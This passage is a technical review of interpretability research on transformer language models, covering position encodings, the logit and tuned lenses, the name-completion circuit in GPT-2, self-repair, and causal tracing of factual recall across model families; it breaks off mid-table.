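Rotary models have no position matrix to plot, but their hidden states still contain information about position. Song and Zhong averaged the hidden states at each position in four models with three kinds of position encoding. After subtracting the overall average, they measured the size of these position averages relative to the whole hidden states.

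| Model | Encoding | Estimated dimensions | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned vectors | 11.4 | 0.84 |
| BERT base | Learned vectors | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| BLOOM 560M | ALiBi | 10.2 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 9.4 | 0.14 |

In all four models, the averages follow a smooth curve in about ten dimensions, often a spiral. Other models therefore share GPT-2's low-dimensional position curve, but it is less prominent in them. In Llama 2, it makes up a much smaller part of the hidden state. Researchers who generalized from GPT-2 would wrongly expect position to be among the largest signals in other models' residual streams.

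Rotary embeddings encode only the distance between tokens, so absolute position has to enter another way. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) traces it to the causal mask, which gives later positions more tokens to divide their attention among, and to the residual stream. The first position is particularly important in the residual stream because it can attend only to itself and so develops differently from the rest. The paper separates the two sources by removing the mask from trained models and measuring how much absolute-position information remains. The split is approximate, because removing the mask also changes the hidden states. But Yedidia's experiments suggested much the same sources in GPT-2, so the role of the mask has carried over to rotary models better than the helix has.

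The mask can also work against the rotary scheme. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that rotary embeddings make a layer slightly favour nearby tokens, while the mask increases the influence of early tokens with every layer. According to *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025), the main benefit of rotary embeddings is faster training. Models without any encoding can get position from the mask and in principle compute the same things, but they performed worse than rotary models throughout training.

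Researchers have also found helix-like curves in newer models, but for a different quantity, the number of characters since the last line break. A model needs this count to continue text with a fixed line width. Gurnee and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents it on a curve in six dimensions, which hold 95% of the variance of the average vectors. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in open models, using text wrapped at 150 characters. It used a linear probe, a simple regression on the hidden states, to predict the count and measured the fit by R², where 1 is a perfect prediction.

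| Model | Best R² of probe | Variance in top three directions | Correct line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 78.8% | 12–20% across the four sizes |
| Pythia 160M | 0.74 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.72 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 97.1% | Not given |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.85 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.87 | 93.9% | 77.9% |

GPT-2 has a helix for token positions, but its curve for character positions is the weakest of the models compared. The other models all use rotary embeddings. Pythia 410M predicts line breaks far better than the much larger GPT-2 XL, so size doesn't explain the difference. T-Tech suspects the training data, and the Pile, which Pythia was trained on, contains many kinds of text with fixed line widths.

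T-Tech's evidence that the curves are helices is weaker than its evidence that the models track the count. In the top two directions, the curves turn 1.8 to 1.9 degrees per character on average, or roughly 260 to 290 degrees over a whole line. PCA tends to turn any smooth path into an arch, and such an arch also turns about 270 degrees around its centre. A smooth path that isn't a helix would therefore also show a turn of this size and a fitted period close to the line length.

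Interventions are more informative than the shape. When Gurnee and colleagues erased the six dimensions in Haiku, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing one count's average vector with another's changed where the model broke the line. They also found attention heads that rotate the curve for the current count relative to the curve for the line width, so that the two align just before the line is full. People had proposed that GPT-2's helix exists to allow this kind of rotation, but Gurnee and colleagues found it in a different model and for a different quantity. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) uses a fixed helix as a fine-tuning target to improve Llama 3.1 8B's line breaks.

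## The logit lens on GPT-2 and on other models

The *logit lens* is a method for turning a model's hidden states into words. Like the position helix, it became known through GPT-2, and it works much worse on several models of similar design. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020), along with a general picture of how such models work, in which a model makes a rough guess about the next token early on and refines it layer by layer.

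### Reading a guess from the middle of the network

A transformer normalizes its last hidden state and multiplies it by the output matrix W_U to get a score, or logit, for every token. The logit lens does the same with the hidden state h_ℓ after an earlier layer ℓ:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U · LN(h_ℓ)

The tokens with the highest scores are the reading. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the model's real final scores are

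W_U · LN(h_ℓ + Σ_{k>ℓ} F_k)

where F_k is the amount that layer k adds. The lens therefore gives the prediction the model would make if all later layers added nothing.

nostalgebraist ran the 48-layer GPT-2 XL on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" at an early layer and the correct "oregressive" at later ones. After "model with 175", the top token was "million" at first and a comma at the final layer, although the actual next word is "billion". The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right general kind, and by the middle layers the model's final choice was usually among the top candidates.

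The current token almost never ranked first in the lens's readings. After the first layer, the readings already resembled the model's output more than its input, so nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 converts its input into predictions immediately. The current token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, so some trace of the input remains. GPT-2 can also carry information that the lens misses. Given a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", it correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the readings only in the last few layers.

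The design doesn't guarantee that the lens will work. A model could rotate its hidden states differently at every layer without changing its outputs, and the lens's readings would then be meaningless. nostalgebraist argued that GPT-2 doesn't do this because each layer only adds to the stream and because weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones. Both reasons apply to most transformers, so the lens should work on most of them.

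### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M

In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the lens extracted nothing useful from GPT-Neo. Running the hidden state through the model's last layer before reading it helped only partly. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that even with this extra step, the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo 2.7B before layer 21. The lens also worked poorly on BLOOM and OPT 125M, where the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

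The lens can also be biased even when its readings look sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the model's average output probabilities. For most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits. A change in the readings from one layer to the next may therefore reflect a shrinking bias in the lens rather than a change in the model's prediction.

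Reports of the logit lens failing have also been overgeneralized. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites Belrose and colleagues for the claim that the lens fails entirely on BLOOM and OPT, but they name only the smallest OPT model as a failure.

### Possible causes

Tied embeddings seem like an obvious explanation for why the logit lens returns the input token on BLOOM and OPT. When a model uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, the residual stream starts out containing the current token's output vector. A vector's dot product with itself is usually larger than with other vectors, so the lens will return the input token until later layers remove or outweigh that component.

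But the released versions of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT all have tied embeddings, and GPT-2 is easy to read, so tying may make the echo of the input possible but isn't enough to cause it. Separate matrices don't make a model easy to read either. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the lens to look for the answers to simple questions in Gemma 2 2B, which has tied embeddings, and in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, which do not. In all four models, Billa found almost no correct answers in the first 70–80% of the layers and many in the last quarter.

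A second possible cause is a constant that the lens leaves out. If later layers always add roughly the same vector, the model can come to rely on it. The lens sets those additions to zero, so the output matrix receives a vector unlike those it normally gets. GPT-Neo 125M has a large constant even in its token embeddings. They have an average length of 11.4, and their mean has a length of 11, so the part that distinguishes one token from another has a length of only about 3.

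Outlier dimensions could also distort the readings, because they are unevenly distributed across layers. However, GPT-2 has prominent ones as well.

The last candidate explanation is drift, a gradual change in how the model represents the same information. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues compared how the coordinates of the hidden state vary together at different layers. Two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. With those removed, layers still became steadily less similar with distance, so drift in Pythia isn't just an effect of outliers. But drift would explain the failures only if BLOOM drifted more than GPT-2, which these measurements don't show.

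### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' *tuned lens* corrects the hidden state before reading it. It has a learned matrix A_ℓ and a learned vector b_ℓ for each layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The vector can supply a missing constant, and the matrix can undo drift or shrink an outlier dimension. Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ so that the readings match the model's final output as closely as possible, and leaves the model unchanged. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

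The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens across the model families tested, including GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, it also had much less bias and gave sensible readings in the early layers. These improvements don't show which cause was responsible, since one affine map can correct for all of them at once.

Where the plain lens works, the correction changes the details more than the overall picture. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the plain and corrected lenses on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. The table gives the share of tokens for which the top reading was correct.

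| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Both lenses show steady improvement, most of it in the second half of the network.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. After the first layer of Pythia, more than 75% of the top readings were among the ten most common tokens, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. Later layers overturned almost 80% of these early readings, which Gupta and colleagues call statistical guesses. But a lens trained to match the final output will do best by predicting common tokens whenever a hidden state offers little usable information, so it's hard to tell whether the model has made an early guess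 or none at all. To check for such a bias, they retrained the lens with a thousand times fewer updates for the most common token, but that token still dominated the early layers. This makes a simple training bias less likely, but it doesn't settle whether the model itself represents a guess.

Their best evidence for refinement comes from an experiment that doesn't need a lens. While Pythia 6.9B answered a multiple-choice question, they replaced its hidden state at one layer with a hidden state from a question about sentiment. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they replaced the state in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they replaced it in a late one. The switch happened at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked only valid options at the top. The model evidently computes the kind of answer before the specific answer.

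Belrose and colleagues also tested Pythia 6.9B without the tuned lens. They removed each of its 32 layers in turn, and only removing the first did serious damage. At every layer, the update pointed in a direction that reduces the loss at least 95% of the time, though only slightly. Both results fit a model that improves its prediction in many small steps.

### Information the model has not used yet

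A trained lens may find information in the hidden state that the model doesn't use. In Billa's experiments, a more powerful probe, a small neural network trained on the correct answers, extracted the right answer to every geography question from Gemma 2 2B, although Gemma answered only 60.1% of them correctly. The probe had evidently found or learned answers that the model did not produce.

Belrose and colleagues reduced this risk by training the tuned lens to match the model's own predictions, including its mistakes, so that the lens isn't rewarded for being more accurate than the model. They also tested whether the lens and the model depend on the same information. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions that most affected the lens and replaced the hidden state's value along each one with its average. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of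 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the hidden state's values along the ten most important directions with values from other texts. The lens's and the model's outputs tended to change in similar ways, somewhat more so for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These tests are a good answer to the objection that the lens finds information the model doesn't use. They are a weaker answer to a stronger objection in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, that a lens fitted by regression can pick up concepts the model computes only later. Suppose a hidden state identifies Michael Jordan but the model has not yet retrieved his sport. A trained lens could learn to map "Michael Jordan" to "basketball" by itself. Erasing Jordan's identity would then make "basketball" less likely in the outputs of both the lens and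 the model, so the lens would pass both tests while placing the answer several layers too early.

### Disagreements in Qwen, Gemma and Pythia

Billa trained tuned lenses for Qwen2.5 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B and compared them with the logit lens. The tuned lenses found answers 2 to 5 layers earlier. At layer 22 of Gemma, for instance, the tuned lens read 69.8% of the geography answers correctly, compared with 26.0% for the logit lens.

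Billa then used the lenses to choose a layer for steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state to push the model towards a particular answer. The table shows the layer chosen with each lens in Gemma (layers 0 to 25) and the effect of steering there as a share of the largest effect at any layer.

| Task | Best layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (8%) |
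| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 (100%) | 25 (−2%) |
| Sequences | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (47%) |
| Opposites, plurals and tenses | 23 | 24 (99.7%) | 22 (88%) |
| Geography | 22 | 25 (0.1%) | 22 (100%) |

The logit lens did better than the tuned lens on four of the five tasks, and its one miss disappeared when Billa excluded the last layer. A steering vector works best if it already lines up with the output matrix, and the logit lens measures that alignment. The tuned lens measures how well a linear map can predict the final answer, which may be possible several layers earlier. The evidence is thin for two tasks, because the steering vectors for analogies came from only three examples of the target answer, and those for opposites, plurals and tenses from only four.

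The disagreement at the last layer is probably a measurement error. Billa reports that at the last layer of Qwen, the logit lens read 0.2% of geography answers correctly, while the tuned lens read 57.6%. The tuned lens did not repair the drop in Gemma, and Billa describes its effect in Pythia as a repair in one place and as neutral in another. At the true last layer, the logit lens is by definition the model's own output, and *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that the two matched more than 99% of the time at that layer. Common software returns the last hidden state after the final normalization, so a script that normalizes it again would distort the reading. That could explain the drop without any special structure in Gemma.

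### Refinement is more general than readability

Results from several model families and experiments that don't depend on a lens support gradual refinement. Being easy to read with the plain logit lens is closer to a quirk of GPT-2. OPT 125M has nearly the same design as GPT-2 small, including learned position vectors, tied embeddings and normalization before each block, so the difference in readability probably comes from training. Retraining GPT-2 small with OPT's data and settings would test this.

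A newer method gives another hint that GPT-2 is unusual. The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), replaces the tuned lens's trained map with a measured one:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over positions t′ ≥ t and over many texts

It then computes W_U · LN(J_ℓ h_ℓ). The matrix J_ℓ describes how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final hidden states at the same and later positions. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens. Because J_ℓ is based on the effects of small changes and not on correlations, the method should be less prone to the Michael Jordan error.

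In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a self-described beginner found that the plain logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small, scored by how highly each lens ranked the model's next token. The Jacobian lens is meant to find words the model may produce at any later point, but it also did worse on the next five tokens. The fit used at most 150 texts, and leaving out the first 32 positions improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, so a better fit might narrow the gap further.

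The Jacobian lens also suggests a limit to the refinement picture. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the readings in its middle layers included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The next token dominated the readings only in the last few layers. Middle layers can therefore hold intermediate results as well as early guesses, as GPT-2's did with "plasma". A logit-lens reading that makes no sense as a next token is thus poor evidence that a layer has done nothing useful.

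## Circuits first found in GPT-2: name completion, self-repair and factual recall

A lens can show what a hidden state contains, but not which components put it there. To find those components, researchers alter parts of the network and measure how the output changes. In GPT-2, such experiments revealed the best-known circuit in any language model, showed that later attention heads can make up for missing ones, and led to the claim that feed-forward blocks store facts. These three results have held up very differently in other models.

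### Mary, John and 26 attention heads

A reader expects the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to end with "Mary". A simple rule gives this answer: list the names so far, cross out any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this task, which they called indirect object identification, and concluded that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out roughly this rule.

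They worked backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They ran the model on a normal prompt and on a copy with three unrelated names, in which nobody is the obvious recipient. Then they inserted one head's output from the second run into the first, but only along a chosen route, such as the direct route to the final scores. If the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" shrank, the head mattered along that route. After finding the heads that directly affect the answer, they looked for the heads that feed into those, and so on.

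| Head type | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | The token after the first "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | The second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals a repeat |
| Induction | The second "John" | Attends to the token after the first "John", using the record left there |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | The last token, "to" | Attends to the second "John" and steers the name movers away from "John" |
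| Name mover | "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
| Negative name mover | "to" | Attends to names and lowers their scores |
| Backup name mover | "to" | Takes over the copying when someone removes the name movers |

On average, the three name movers put 59% of their attention on the correct name. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took a name's vector from early in the network, passed it through the part of each head that determines its output, and converted the result to token scores. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

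Induction heads usually help to continue repeated sequences by predicting "B" after "A B … A". In this circuit, they unexpectedly serve mainly to pass on where the first "John" stood, as do the duplicate token heads. Altering the position information in the output of these two types of head reduced the gap between the two names almost as much as altering the S-inhibition heads did, while changing the name and keeping the position had little effect.

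The gap was still 87% of its normal size when Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average values. But they also searched for, and found, sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The circuit therefore leaves out parts that the model can use.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts on which the rule should fail. Adding "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the sentence makes both names occur twice, so the rule excludes both. GPT-2 small still ranked "Mary" higher about 89% of the time.

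| Mentions of "Mary" | Score gap in the full model | Score gap in the isolated circuit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 |

On the altered prompts, the circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain because of how researchers isolate it. They replace every route into the duplicate token heads with an average, except the one from the second "John", so the isolated circuit can detect only the repetition of "John". When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the same heads, plus some extra connections. The heads thus work across several prompt formats within GPT-2 small, but the simple rule fits only the format Wang and colleagues started from.

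### The same task in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium. It also has a few heads that directly affect the answer, but not all of them attend to the two names.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, June 2026) reported a fuller comparison of three models that use about 1 billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 7 billion parameters in total, but each layer sends each token through only eight of its 64 alternative feed-forward blocks.

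Xu chose heads by their attention patterns. For example, the candidate name movers were the five heads that attended most to the recipient relative to the subject at the last token. Xu then replaced the chosen heads' outputs with averages and measured how often the recipient's name was still the model's top prediction. For the two name-specific types, the table also gives the change from removing random heads in the same layers, averaged over ten draws.

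| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous token | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 (random: +3) | −17 (random: −10) | −18 (random: −1) |
| S-inhibition | −33 (random: −4) | −32 (random: −7) | +1 (random: −11) |

All three models have heads with all four attention patterns, but removing them has very different effects. Previous-token heads are essential in Pythia, while removing them slightly helps OLMo. Removing the same eight heads from Pythia did not affect its accuracy on a task about completing a range of years, so the harm is not just general damage. In OLMo, S-inhibition heads matter most, and the effect of removing name movers is hard to distinguish from the effects of random removals, which varied by about 9 points. In OLMoE, only removing the name movers clearly reduced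 accuracy.

But an effect can be missed if only accuracy is measured. Removing the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE cut the gap between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95, although the right name usually stayed on top. The 26-point gain from removing previous-token heads may also have little to do with names. OLMoE's top prediction was a function word or punctuation mark on about 41% of prompts, and removing the heads may just have made those less likely.

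The induction heads do work in these models. In a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) found that removing three or four of them almost eliminated each model's ability to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, although the models succeeded only 1–5% of the time before the removal. Unlike in GPT-2 small, the induction heads don't seem to be needed for the name task. Duplicate token heads could be doing the same job, but Xu did not test those.

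Xu also tested number ranges, ordered sequences such as weekdays, and matching people to cities. Xu reports that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model had the same most important head type with a similar effect size. Previous-token heads were the most important type in OLMoE on three of the four tasks and in OLMo on one, but their effect sizes differed. The head types are therefore more general than Wang and colleagues' list of 26 heads, but the ways models combine them are not. Xu compared only one trained copy of each model, so it's unclear whether the differences come from the design, the data or the seed. In the companion paper, even small models trained from different seeds used different heads for the same task.

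### Is GPT-2 small bad at the task?

Xu reports that GPT-2 small can't complete the names reliably. That would be odd, since Wang and colleagues found the name-completion circuit in that model, and other studies report much higher scores.

| Study | Prompts | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100,000 | Recipient scores above subject | 99.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 100,000 | Average probability of recipient | 49% |
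| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 300 | First generated word is the recipient | 79.7% |
| Xu | 500 | Recipient scores above subject | 57% |
| Xu | 500 | Recipient is the top prediction | 13% |

Some of these results differ because the studies measured different things. Ranking "Mary" above "John" is much easier than ranking it above all 50,256 other entries in the vocabulary, since "gave a drink to" can also continue with "the" or "her". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports the figure of roughly 80%, counting an answer as correct only if the first word the model generated was the right name.

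The wording of the prompts also affected their score. Of the 61 failures, 42 came from the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys". On the other prompts, GPT-2 small was right 92.5% of the time. "The keys to" often continues with "the car" or "the house", so in many of these failures the model may have predicted a sensible continuation while still ranking "Mary" above "John". When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new sets of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" was still 75% to 93%.

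Neither explanation accounts for Xu's 57%. It uses the same measure as Wang and colleagues' 99.3%, and Xu's prompts closely follow Wang and colleagues' example sentence. Pythia 1B scored 99.8% on the same prompts, so they have no obvious flaw.

The most likely explanation is that Xu tested a different model. In the paper on the name task, Xu calls the model "GPT-2 124M" without specifying whose parameters it used. In the companion paper, Xu uses that label for a model with GPT-2's design that was trained on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, with Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT code. That model's parameters differ from those of the GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019.

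If that model produced the low score, Xu's comparison would unintentionally show that the design of GPT-2 small is not enough to produce the ability. Two networks with the same number of layers and heads would perform very differently, one with a near-perfect preference and the other close to guessing. Running Xu's 500 prompts on OpenAI's parameters would settle the question in minutes.

### Backup heads without dropout

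Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking that they hadn't missed any name movers. They removed all three name movers at once and expected the model to fail, but the gap between the names shrank by only 5%. Eight other heads in the later layers now had a larger effect on the answer. Half of these closely resembled name movers before the removal, while others normally copied both names or tended to copy the subject.

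They suspected that dropout in GPT-2's training had favored networks with redundant components. If so, backup heads would be a quirk of an older training method, since Pythia and most later models were trained without dropout.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without any form of dropout. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and compared two measures of how much a layer matters. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top token, computed with the logit lens. The *total effect* is how far that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on an unrelated prompt.

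In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's score, lowered it less when an attention layer that had raised it was missing. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

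McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, which they describe as disproving the dropout hypothesis. Dropout could still make self-repair stronger in GPT-2, but finding out would require training the same model with and without it.

### How far self-repair extends

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers of one model and used only prompts about facts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads and used ordinary pretraining text, about a million tokens for most models. They found self-repair in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, at sizes from about 120 million to 7 billion parameters. They define it as

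self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's score and Δdirect is the change in the head's own contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Each head matters for only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Self-repair was clear for many heads in the later layers, but it was rarely complete. The amount of repair also varied widely between tokens, even for the same head, from none to so much that the score ended up higher than before.

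They even found self-repair for heads in Pythia's last layer. With Pythia's parallel layout, only the final normalization comes after these heads. Its divisor S grows with the length of the hidden state. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the hidden state makes the vector shorter, so the divisor falls to S′ and every other contribution grows:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δdirect

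Suppose the correct token's score is 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution. For one head in Pythia 160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the tokens tested when Rushing and Nanda replaced the head's output with its output on another text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. Across models, they estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, but they consider this a rough indication because the ratios vary so much.

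A small number of neurons in the MLPs account for much of the remaining self-repair. These neurons normally cancel part of a head's output, so when the head is removed, the cancellation stops too. In Llama 7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 often made up for at least 10% of one head's effect. The neurons involved vary from token to token. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens.

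Self-repair therefore has several causes, and the part due to normalization is a side effect of how researchers remove heads. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some of the rest follows from gradual refinement. If several heads can each do a job and leave a signal that it is done, a later head will do it whenever an earlier one has not. The backup name movers fit this idea, because they also move names in ordinary text and start doing so on the name task when they receive the hidden state that normally goes to the name movers. However, Rushing and Nanda have the impression that models do not compensate when previous-token and induction heads are removed. That would fit the large loss in Pythia when Xu removed the previous-token heads.

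The effect first looked like a quirk of GPT-2's dropout but appeared in every model family these studies tested. It also complicates Xu's comparison. Xu found that removing Pythia's name movers did no harm, and concluded that they reflect an answer the model has already computed. But removing GPT-2 small's name movers also did almost no harm, and nobody doubts that they normally write the answer. Pythia may have backups too, because removing its name movers and S-inhibition heads together lowered accuracy by 53 points and made the model rank the subject above the correct name, while removing the S-inhibition heads alone lowered accuracy by only 33 points.

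### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

The name task needs only information from the prompt. To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model has to supply a fact it learned in training. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL does this, with a method they call causal tracing. It uses three runs:

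1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved state from the clean run.

The *indirect effect* of that state is the amount of probability that returns:

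IE = P_restored(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at the last token of the subject, after layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues then restored the MLP and attention blocks separately. At that token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, but attention only 1.6.

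A restored state could also matter just because it passes information along. To check whether the MLPs processed that information, Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state as before but "severed" the MLPs at that token by holding their outputs to those from the corrupted run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so the MLPs above them must have been needed to retrieve the fact. Severing attention caused no such loss.

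"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposed that the MLPs in the middle layers store facts. In this account, these MLPs add information about the subject at the last token of its name, and attention in later layers copies the relevant part to the last token of the prompt.

To test this, they rewrote facts by making a small calculated change to the weights of one MLP. After the change, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a standard test. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so getting the new answer is weak evidence that the method found where the old fact was stored. Better evidence comes from a harder set of false statements, where the edits carried over to other wordings without spreading to other subjects, and no competing method did both.

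### Early attention in Qwen

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models: five from the GPT family, three Llama 3 models, five Qwen2.5 models and four released by DeepSeek. For each model, they used 100 facts that it could complete correctly. They looked mainly at the last token of the subject, as Meng and colleagues had done.

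In the GPT and Llama models, restoring the early MLP layers generally had the largest effect. (These "early" layers overlap with the ones Meng and colleagues call "middle", since layer 15 of 48 is in the first third of the network.) In the Qwen models, restoring the early attention layers also had a large effect, and in Qwen2.5 1.5B that effect was concentrated in a single layer.

The severing test gave a different result. Choe and colleagues severed the layers where each kind of block's effect was most concentrated and measured how much of the restoration effect disappeared.

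| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 84% |

By this test, all four models depend mainly on MLPs, and attention matters less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. They therefore ran a third test, in which they set the output of attention or the MLPs to zero in five consecutive layers at the subject's last token. They counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens resembled words associated with the subject on Wikipedia. Zeroing the early MLPs reduced this number substantially in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, and zeroing early attention did so in Qwen2.5 1.5B. They concluded that Qwen stores many of its facts in early attention layers.

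The third test doesn't really justify that conclusion, because it measures whether the model produces words related to the subject, not whether it gives the right answer. Setting outputs to zero can also do damage unrelated to facts. Wang and colleagues avoided zeroing outputs because later layers may rely on a component's average output, as Llama 2 does with its massive activations. Replacing the attention outputs with their averages would be a fairer test.

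All three results make sense if early attention in Qwen identifies the subject and the MLPs then look up facts about it. Attention might, for example, combine "Space" and "Needle" into one vector. Restoring attention's output would then restore the subject's identity, and so the answer. In the severing test, the restored hidden state would already contain that identity, so blocking attention would have little effect, while blocking the MLPs would prevent the lookup. In the third test, the MLPs would have no usable subject to look up. Qwen would then differ from GPT-2 in how it identifies a subject, but not necessarily in where it stores facts.

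One result from Choe and colleagues counts against the simplest version of this explanation. When they repeated the tracing with single-token subjects, where there is nothing to combine, early attention still had a larger effect in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. But a head can also attend to its own position and add a transformed copy of the subject, which would restore the subject's identity just as well. Editing would be a more direct test. If changing one MLP in Qwen rewrites facts as cleanly as it does in GPT-2 XL, there is little reason to think that Qwen stores them in attention.

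### Can architecture be the cause?

Choe and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, but Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 have nearly identical architectures. Both use the same position scheme, normalization and type of feed-forward block, as well as grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. The study's own comparison shows no design feature that explains the difference.

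| Model | MLP width | Heads in all layers | Grouped-query attention | Vocabulary | Reported site of recall |
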